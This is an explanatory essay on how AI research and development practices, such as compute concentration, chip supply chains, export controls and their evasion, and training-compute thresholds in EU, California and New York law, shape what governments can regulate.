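# How the way AI is researched and developed limits what governments can regulate

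## How AI is developed and what a regulator has to do

AI regulation is the laws, standards and official supervision through which governments try to limit the harm AI can do. Much of it concerns use, as when a bank scores loan applicants by algorithm or a hospital buys diagnostic software. A newer part concerns development, the work of building the most capable systems. What a government can do there depends a good deal on how developers organise that work, including who owns the computers and employs the experts, how often new systems appear, how hard the firms compete, and whether a finished system stays on a company's own machines or is put online for anyone to copy.

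A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability that exists at the time. The developer is the organisation that trains a model and decides whether and how to release it.

### From experiment to release

Before a company commits to a large training run for a frontier model, its researchers test designs and data mixtures in many smaller experiments, which together can cost far more than the run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this went to the final training runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for scaling experiments, basic research, synthetic data (training material that other models generate) and similar work. Epoch AI has since found the same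 pattern at other developers. Most of the money is spent finding out what works, so a competitor who learns this could reproduce the result for a fraction of the price.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers next gather an immense quantity of text, images and other material, remove duplicates and filter out some of what is harmful. Then they begin pre-training, the large training run. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight. Whenever the network gets an example wrong, the training program adjusts the weights a little to reduce the error, and it does this over billions or trillions of examples. After training, the weights hold what the model has learned. They are stored in computer files, and anyone who has those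 files and enough hardware can run the model and alter it.

Compute, the computing work that goes into training or running a model, comes up so often in AI policy because models require so much arithmetic. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Pre-training a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing such a system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

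The training run produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but no particular style of behavior. Developers then change how the model behaves by fine-tuning it, which means training it further at a small fraction of the original cost. They may train it on specialist material, such as a large set of radiological images. They may also reward answers that human raters prefer, or answers in mathematics and coding that a program verifies as correct. They alternate training and testing until the company is satisfied with the results. Finally, engineers add other software around the model: a chat window, web access, filters that block harmful requests, and tools that let it carry out long tasks as an "agent".

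In practice these stages overlap, as the history of one model shows. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published a system card (a technical account of a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview. Its staff had tested "snapshots", copies of the model from different points in training, and a version without safeguards. Early signs during training suggested the model was very strong, so the company held a 24-hour internal review, its first of that kind, before letting staff use an early version widely from 24 February. Internal deployment is this use of a model inside the company that developed it, often before any public release.

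Anthropic also gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, who examined it for risks such as cyberattack and loss of control. In the company's own tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic therefore released it only to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity. The company chose this restriction even though its safety framework, the published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, did not require it. By the time the public could read the system card, the model had been in use inside the company for more than a month. Outsiders generally know least about this stage of internal use, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

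Claude Mythos Preview is a closed model, which means the developer keeps the weights and others can use the model only through the developer's service or a partner's. The developer can therefore decide who gets access to which version. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released a new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is available without those safeguards to a few trusted partners. By contrast, anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also publishes its data and code.

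Developers keep updating their models after release, and other people change them too. A firm may build a customer-service chatbot on another company's closed model, or fine-tune an open-weight one. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. This doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights, so it can spread the abilities of closed models as well. According to Bengio and colleagues, some researchers have made it work with as few as 1,000 examples. A system in everyday use may therefore have had several makers, some of whom have had no contact with each other.

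### The four regulatory tasks

To supervise this process, a government has to find the developer, decide what the rules cover, learn what the developer is doing, and intervene in time. Regulators in any industry have the same four tasks. A nuclear power station is a clear example because the tasks are about as easy to carry out there as anywhere.

In the United States, nobody may build or operate a commercial nuclear power plant without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, the applicant files the design, comprehensive data on the site and an analysis of hypothetical accidents, and the NRC holds a public meeting near the proposed location. The regulator therefore knows who the developer is and where the plant will stand before construction begins. It is also clear which projects need a license,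 because a commercial power reactor is easy to identify.

Learning what the operator is doing takes more effort, but the means are straightforward. Each plant has at least two resident inspectors. The NRC says that on an ordinary day they visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees whether anything worries them. They may stay at one plant for no more than seven years, to protect their objectivity. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants*, operators also send the agency performance figures every three months, which it publishes along with its inspection reports. Changes that the NRC (2026) announced in March will reduce baseline inspection hours by an estimated 38 per cent, though every operating plant will keep its two resident inspectors.

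The licensing procedure gives the NRC time to intervene before a plant operates. Under a combined licence, a finished plant may not start up until the NRC has verified that the required inspections and tests are complete, and the agency must give public notice at least 180 days before the scheduled date for loading fuel. If something goes wrong later, the NRC can require immediate action, including a shutdown.

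This is partly due to the agency's legal powers and partly due to the reactor itself, which stays in one place, takes years to build, and can't be copied over a network. Claude Mythos Preview made the corresponding step, from experiment to working system, after a day's review inside the company that made it.

### Scherer's diagnosis

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), written when very few laws dealt specifically with AI, the lawyer Matthew Scherer gave an early and still useful account of why AI would be hard to supervise in this way. Some of the obstacles he listed come from the technology itself. AI has no agreed definition, and a system that learns may act in ways its designers did not foresee or cannot control. But Scherer held that some of the features most troublesome to regulators come from the way people can research and develop AI.

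Scherer compared AI with the "public risks" of the twentieth century. Peter Huber used that phrase for threats to health or safety that come from central or mass production, spread widely, and lie largely outside the understanding and control of the people who bear them. Scherer's examples were nuclear technology, mass-produced consumer goods, industrial pollution and toxic chemicals. All of them required expensive facilities, so outside government only large corporations could create them, and the staff generally had to be on site. Companies could hardly do this work in secret, so regulators had little trouble finding out who was creating the risks and where.

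Scherer argued that AI work can be *discreet* because it needs little visible infrastructure. Anyone with a reasonably modern personal computer and an internet connection could contribute from a garage, a dorm room or the lobby of a train station. The legal scholar John McGinnis had written in 2009 that institutions no richer than colleges were doing AI research, and Scherer thought even this overstated the resources a person needed. Of the four features, Scherer found this one the most jarring compared with older risks. It can also make it harder for a regulator to find the developer.

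The work can also be *diffuse*, meaning that the people working on one component are far apart and have no common employer. Scherer's example was scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code that volunteers maintain online. By mid-April 2015 they had made more than 18,000 changes to it. On one day that month, nine people made nineteen changes. Their profiles listed two in Switzerland, two in France, one in the United States and one in India, while others gave no location. According to a commentary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a team with members on four continents does not have to form a legally recognised organisation, and could use its dispersal to evade regulation.

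AI development can also be *discrete* (as opposed to *discreet*), meaning that different people may design the parts of a system in different places and years, without conscious coordination. A programmer who improves an open library often cannot know who will use it later, or for what. Companies also buy hardware and software off the shelf because it is cheaper, and Scherer expected some AI systems to combine components from many firms. This makes it hard to decide which contributors a rule should cover, and hard for a court to determine who caused an injury. The designer of one part may have finished it years before anyone conceived of the system that did the harm.

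Finally, the work can be *opaque*. A developer may keep the inner workings of a system secret, and outsiders may be unable to reconstruct them from the product. Scherer contrasted this with a car, which has about 30,000 parts, but whose designers, parts makers and repair mechanics all understand how those parts interact. Off-the-shelf software is easy to buy, but its code is often proprietary. Consumers might miss a flaw in the design of a complex AI system, and so might the manufacturers and distributors who build on the system or pass it along.

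Scherer predicted from these features that national rules might have little effect on AI development. Participants in a project may live in several countries and have no contract with one another, so one country's restrictions on its own citizens might hardly affect the result. Large firms could also avoid national rules. AI development needed only cheap infrastructure and a small physical footprint, so a company that found its home country's rules too intrusive could move the work offshore. Scherer thought many would, given the competitive value of advances in AI. This prediction depends on the premise that moving is cheap.

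Scherer still saw ways to regulate AI. Courts had long ago worked out how to divide liability among the makers of a car's components, and a legislature could reduce opacity by requiring companies to publish the code of systems they sell. Scherer also proposed a certification scheme backed by liability rules. Discreet and diffuse work looked harder to regulate, but Scherer noted that the industry might not develop that way. Google had paid $500 million for the British company DeepMind in January 2014, one of more than a dozen AI and robotics purchases in two years, and other large technology companies had big projects of their own. Scherer wrote that if computing power turned out to be crucial, governments and large corporations might be the only ones able to build strong AI for many years.

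### What has changed since 2016

Computing power has turned out to be crucial. The largest AI data centre now running is Amazon and Anthropic's in New Carlisle, Indiana, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach more than twice New Carlisle's present capacity in 2028. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

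A company cannot easily hide a large AI computing site. Epoch AI, a private institute, locates such sites from satellite images, building permits and company statements, and sometimes estimates a site's power from the cooling equipment visible there. It reckons that these power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 per cent of the time. Its *AI data centers* page lists 86 sites found with these methods, which together hold an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. According to the same page, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

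A satellite image can show an inspector where a data centre is, but not which model is being trained there or what that model can do. A data centre can run many jobs at once or serve several customers, and its owner may not be the company developing the model. SpaceX, for example, rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own AI business.

The publication of weights has given small operators far more to work with than Scherer could have had in mind. Some open models now run on a personal computer. In a review of 2025, Epoch AI judged that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. Distillation also helps small operators, and Bengio and colleagues add that new methods of spreading training over many separate machines have made some projects less dependent on large central facilities. A volunteer who could send a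 few lines of code to scikit-learn in 2015 can now download a finished model, fine-tune it at home and post the altered weights for others to use, all without telling the developer.

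## Concentrated computing power as a point of control

A company has to train a frontier model on many thousands of chips before anyone can download it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued that this hardware gives governments an unusually effective point of intervention in AI development. They based their case on a comparison of compute with the other things a developer needs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Five of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, one of the companies that regulating compute would affect.

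### Why chips are easier to govern than code

An algorithm is information, so once a researcher publishes it, anyone can easily copy it, and removing the original does not remove the copies. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Data and model weights are hard to control for much the same reason. A government could try to track talented people instead, but Sastry and colleagues note that talent is hard to measure and that privacy and freedom of association rightly limit such efforts.

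Chips are physical objects, and large numbers of them are hard to hide, even in a country that does not invite inspection. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, based partly on satellite images, estimates that one Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip.

AI developers must own chips or rent time on someone else's, and the owner can cut off a renter's access. Unlike an algorithm, which any number of people can use at once, a given share of a chip's capacity can serve only one developer at a time. Regulators can also count chips, and each chip has a known maximum speed, so the size of a cluster (a group of chips working as one system) indicates what its owner could train on it.

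Sastry and colleagues thought that regulating only the use of finished models, and not their development, would not protect people from the most severe risks. Training is the hardest stage to conceal, but a single copy of a finished model needs relatively few chips to run, so regulators could not find every copy. Thieves might also steal the weights of a closed model and run it themselves, and a model might do harm while its developer was still using it internally.

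### The firms that make the chips

Very few companies supply the chips used for AI. Nvidia designs most of the graphics processing units (GPUs) that data centres use, and Sastry and colleagues put its share of that market above 90 per cent. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It needs machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a rival could not quickly produce an alternative.

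Chip design has become less concentrated because cloud companies now design their own chips. At the end of 2025, Google's own chips, called TPUs, had the computing power of almost 4 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That was about a fifth of the world's AI compute.

China's position shows how much the supply chain can constrain a country that lacks access to parts of it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's supply of usable memory will be 73 times Huawei's in 2026. It expects the gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows, but by then Nvidia should get much more computing out of each gigabyte.

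### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Five American companies own most finished AI chips: Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI calculated that they held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rented abroad.

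Computing power is similarly concentrated by location. Epoch AI's analysis of customs records indicates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Such figures go out of date quickly because new computing capacity is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use. The table lists Epoch AI's estimates of what five leading developers were using in December 2025, along with their main suppliers according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

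| Developer | Compute in use (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

Together these developers used about 6 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 30% of the world's total. The rest went to other cloud customers, advertising and recommendation systems, and many smaller users.

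Some cloud companies also invest in the AI developers they supply. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had acquired equity and rights to a share of revenue, and the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. A government that asks cloud companies to monitor developers is therefore asking some of them to report on businesses they have a stake in.

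### Customer checks and reports from cloud providers

Cloud providers could still tell a government who is using their chips and how much. Sastry and colleagues list compulsory reporting of training compute as one option for making AI development more visible. Under such a scheme, a provider would first identify each customer and its ultimate owner, so that a shell company could not rent chips for someone else. It would then measure the customer's use, much as it already does for billing.

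The provider calculates a customer's compute by multiplying the number of chips by their maximum speed, the fraction of that speed in use, and the time. If a customer rents 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and uses 40 per cent of that capacity for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), the total is about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If this exceeds the compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies, the provider reports the customer, so the government knows which developer to question.

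However, the provider may not know what the chips were used for. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and serving its products, so a regulator could learn little about any one training run from the company's total. A developer could also split a run between two providers, and neither would see the full amount. Google and Meta own most of their chips, so they would have to report on themselves.

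Such reports could expose trade secrets and customers' private business. Sastry and colleagues therefore recommend excluding small-scale computing from the controls and developing ways to verify a workload without revealing its content.

The United States has no good public count of the compute that Chinese companies rent from its own cloud providers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only place the amount between about 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, and its author knew of no provider that shared the figure with the public or the government. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government needs a customer identification scheme just to enforce the chip rules it already has.

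Customers are harder to identify when there are many of them. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the country. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Far fewer customers rent thousands of chips at once, so a provider can reasonably take a week to check each one.

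### Export licences for chips

The US government has gone furthest in controlling sales of the chips themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A year later it extended the requirement to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains.

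An exporter first works out a chip's total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of computing power, and where the buyer and its parent company are headquartered. If the sale needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS. In January 2026, with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, BIS began to review some sales to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Nvidia's H200 is among the chips that qualify.

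ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists several of the conditions. The computing power exported may not exceed half of what goes to customers in the United States. The exporter must describe how the buyer will screen its own customers, and must name any remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran or five other places. According to the Federal Register, an independent laboratory must also test every shipment before it leaves the country, to confirm that the chips match the application. BIS and other agencies then decide on the application.

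For years the licensing system did not cover rented computing power. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore legally use the same chip in a third country. Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that a US agency was mapping these arrangements by August 2026, after Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, drew attention to them.

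A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 was meant to close the gap by bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. An H200 has less than 21,000 TPP, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, so a customer would cross the threshold with somewhere above 570 of them, a tiny fraction of the chips in a frontier training run.

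BIS anticipated some ways around the rule. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by dividing a customer's work among linked buildings. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Operators that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the buyer is a US-headquartered company, in which case the exporter files reports instead. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt, as Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

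The licence still applies to the chip, and the export rules largely do not cover cloud service itself. Much therefore depends on what the exporter knows about its buyer's customers, and cloud companies have not had to collect that information systematically.

Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The article appeared a week after the rule took effect, when existing services still had most of their 90 days left, and nobody has yet observed the effect of a complete cut-off. But a chip rule can slow down a company whose release schedule depends this heavily on rented chips.

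### Ways around the controls

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of the country's AI compute but only 3 per cent of the global stock. The paper examines both chips missing from legitimate supply chains and the dealers who sell them inside China, where the trade is legal. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

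Most of these allegations have not been proved in court, and the range around the estimate is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because it is unclear how much smuggling goes undetected. Official trade figures are nevertheless consistent with the indictments. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of those exports. An international chip registry, another option that Sastry and colleagues discuss, could help by showing where each chip should be.

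Distributed training, which spreads one training run over many sites, could make large runs harder to detect. Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging updates to its weights. Long distances slow this exchange, so developers usually put the chips close together. Newer methods let sites exchange updates less often. If these methods become good enough for frontier models, a developer could use many sites that are each too small to stand out in a satellite image or to trigger a cloud provider's report. BIS could count linked data centres together, but it would first have to discover that they were linked. The developer would still need at least as many chips, so records of chip sales should remain useful for longer than searches for large buildings.

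Developers can also learn to achieve the same capability with less computing power. On 23 November the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters (roughly, weights). Z.AI says that a new design lets it match models three or four times that size. A fixed limit on hardware will therefore hold back a given capability only temporarily. It may hold back the frontier for longer, since the leading developers tend to use every chip they can get. Sastry and colleagues also warn that some narrow models could be dangerous without needing much compute. Chip controls would give no warning of such models.

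AI developers also depend on scarce inputs other than compute. Z.AI's larger model, GLM-5.5, is behind schedule partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times. The new chip rule may delay it further, into 2027. Anyone assessing whether the rule slowed Chinese AI will have to separate its effect from that of the barriers to distillation.

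Chip controls have almost no effect on models whose weights are already published, because the training is over. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that governing compute works less well for small deployments, especially when weights are freely available. The controls also do not keep Chinese models off American chips. Cloud companies offer these models to their customers, so Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind the US lead also helps its competitors' models spread.

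### Firms that a government cannot easily do without

The concentration of computing power in a few firms makes them easy to find but hard to confront. When the NRC shuts down a reactor, other power stations can usually make up the supply. A government that ordered Amazon and Google to stop renting out AI chips would cut off most of Anthropic's compute, along with that of countless businesses unconnected to frontier models. Carrying out the threat would do so much damage that a company might reasonably doubt the government would go through with it, even leaving aside any political influence the company has.

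The US government gave way on the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration issued the rule in January 2025, and it would have set up a worldwide licensing system with different terms for different groups of countries. Industry and American allies protested. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the regulation of November 2026 formally removed most of it. The replacement is narrower and favours US-headquartered buyers in the five newly restricted countries. One defence of this preference is that these buyers are less likely to divert chips to China, but they also include the companies that own most of the world's AI compute.

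Most governments do not control the supply of computing power for AI. The critical chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands, the most advanced chips come from Taiwan, and nearly three-quarters of the computing power has gone to the United States. Brazil, for example, can regulate the data centres on its territory, but getting chips for them now depends partly on a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security.

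Restricting access to compute may also weaken governments' control over it. Sastry and colleagues warned that restrictions could encourage countries to build separate supply chains. After the United States tightened its controls on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China. Huawei's output is still small, but BIS has much less control over who in China may buy the company's chips.

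## Deciding which models and developers a rule covers

A government that knows who owns the chips still has to specify which developers its rules cover. Unlike nuclear reactors, AI models differ by degree, from a student's project to Claude Mythos 5, so a legislature has to choose a measurable property and set a threshold for it.

The most direct way to decide which models a rule covers would be to measure how dangerous each one is. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for national and international oversight, agrees in principle but notes that people often learn what a model can do only after training or deploying it. By then the weights exist and a thief could copy them. If a government wants developers to guard the weights during training and test the model before release, both sides need to know beforehand that the rule applies.

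### Why legislators chose training compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that training compute meets this need better than any other measure. Large runs are expensive, so developers plan them carefully and can estimate the compute before they begin. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the developer's data or code. Compute is also hard to fake. A developer could lower its model's score on a benchmark (a standard test) without losing much, but if it uses less compute with the same methods, it gets a weaker model. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also spares small operators. They put the computing cost of a 10^25 FLOP run at about $7 million in 2024, and of a 10^26 FLOP run at about $70 million.

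The link between compute and danger is indirect. More training compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts data, according to regular relationships called scaling laws. A model with lower loss is usually more capable, so it can do more harm if someone misuses it, and more people will rely on it. Heim and Koessler concede that each of these links is loose and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. For example, some abilities appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly, and the harm from any ability depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

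For a standard language model, a developer can estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. It performs about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the formula gives

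C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is nearly four times the EU's main threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but less than half of California's 10^26.

The same formula appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the EU's AI Act. It suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. A developer can instead estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, utilisation and running time, as a cloud provider would. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent.

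Deciding which compute to count is harder. The European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the original training of a stronger model from which the new one is distilled. Two equally capable models can therefore have very different official compute totals.

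### The triggers in force

The EU, California and New York all use training compute, but they draw the line in different places.

| Law | Compute threshold | Company size | In application |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP as a guide, if the model generates language, images or video | No test | Since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | No test | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
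| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | From January 2027 |

The EU's lower figure is only a guide to which models count as general-purpose. Developers must document general-purpose models, but a model that can only transcribe speech stays outside the rules even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk specific to the most capable models that could spread widely through the EU market. The developer must also assess and reduce that risk.

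A developer has to estimate its compute before the large training run starts, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. It can argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. According to the guidelines, a developer can't get an exemption by pointing to its safeguards, because a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

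Many companies modify models they did not train, so the guidelines also define when such a company becomes a "provider" with duties of its own. The usual test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the systemic-risk threshold. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

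The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would meet this test. It defends the rule because it lets companies build on existing models without heavy paperwork, which seems reasonable for a customer-service chatbot. But fine-tuning takes so little compute that a company could alter a powerful model considerably without becoming its provider.

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), covers catastrophic risks, such as a model materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. The bill-summary site PolicyRisk notes that fine-tuning counts towards this total. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. It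 must publish a safety framework, among other things. The think tank Brookings estimates that five to eight companies qualify (Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*).

The revenue test protects small firms, but a new company can train a frontier model with investors' money before it sells anything. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run of 10^26 operations cost about a seventh of the revenue that makes a developer "large". An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million, and the legislature raised it to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

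New York first used a compute test to define large developers, but its legislature later replaced it with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) requires large developers to file disclosure statements from January and a state office to publish a list of those that have filed. The revenue threshold is so high that most of the developers on the list will probably be easy to predict.

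The US federal government also used the 10^26 figure, in a reporting requirement that President Biden introduced in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. In China, a group of scholars included training compute among the criteria for "critical AI" in an early draft of a possible AI law.

### How a fixed number ages

Efficiency gains like the one Z.AI reports for GLM-5.4 weaken a compute threshold just as they weaken a limit on hardware. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. After one year, a developer could match the 405-billion-parameter model with about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The compute needed would fall below the EU's threshold after about fifteen months, and after two years it would be about 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold.

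The exact rate of improvement makes little difference to the problem. The compute needed to match the model's capability would fall below 10^25 FLOP in just under two years if it halved each year, and in ten months if it fell fivefold each year.

Developers have also changed how they use compute. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total at the time. Since then, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards successful attempts. The EU counts the compute used for reinforcement learning before deployment. But the scaling laws that justified the thresholds describe pre-training, so 10^25 FLOP may indicate a different level of capability when much of it is used for reinforcement learning than when all of it is used for pre-training.

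Heim and Koessler cited estimates that small enhancements after pre-training could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. If the improvement matched a fivefold increase, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^25 FLOP, while its official compute total would hardly change.

A model can also give better answers if it does more computing when someone uses it, for instance by working through a problem at length or trying several solutions. Training thresholds do not count this computing, so a regulator who looks only at the training run will miss that the same weights may be harmless with a little of it and worrying with a lot. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, makes the related objection that the AI Act began with a technology-neutral definition of AI systems and the compute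 thresholds moved away from it.

Meanwhile, more and more models cross the line. In February 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) reported that no known model had reached 10^26 FLOP. By April there were two, along with about 30 above 10^25, according to Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They forecast how the totals would grow, with these median estimates and 90 per cent ranges:

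| Training compute | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |

To make the forecast, Kumar and Manning projected that the total compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and estimated how much of it would go into training released models. They then divided this among models of different sizes in the proportions they had observed from 2017 to 2023. When they applied the method to 2020–2023, the true counts all fell within its ranges, which is reassuring, though they had fitted the method to data from the same years. Their database also covers only notable models, so the median forecasts are probably too low.

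The totals include some models that will never reach the EU market, so the EU will not have to supervise them all, but its workload will still grow. EU law defines models with systemic risk as those whose capabilities match or exceed those of "the most advanced models", and the Commission says this level is not fixed. The legal standard therefore rises as the most advanced models improve, while the compute threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP. Each year, more developers above the threshold will be able to argue that their models are no longer among the most advanced, and the Commission will have to assess each case.

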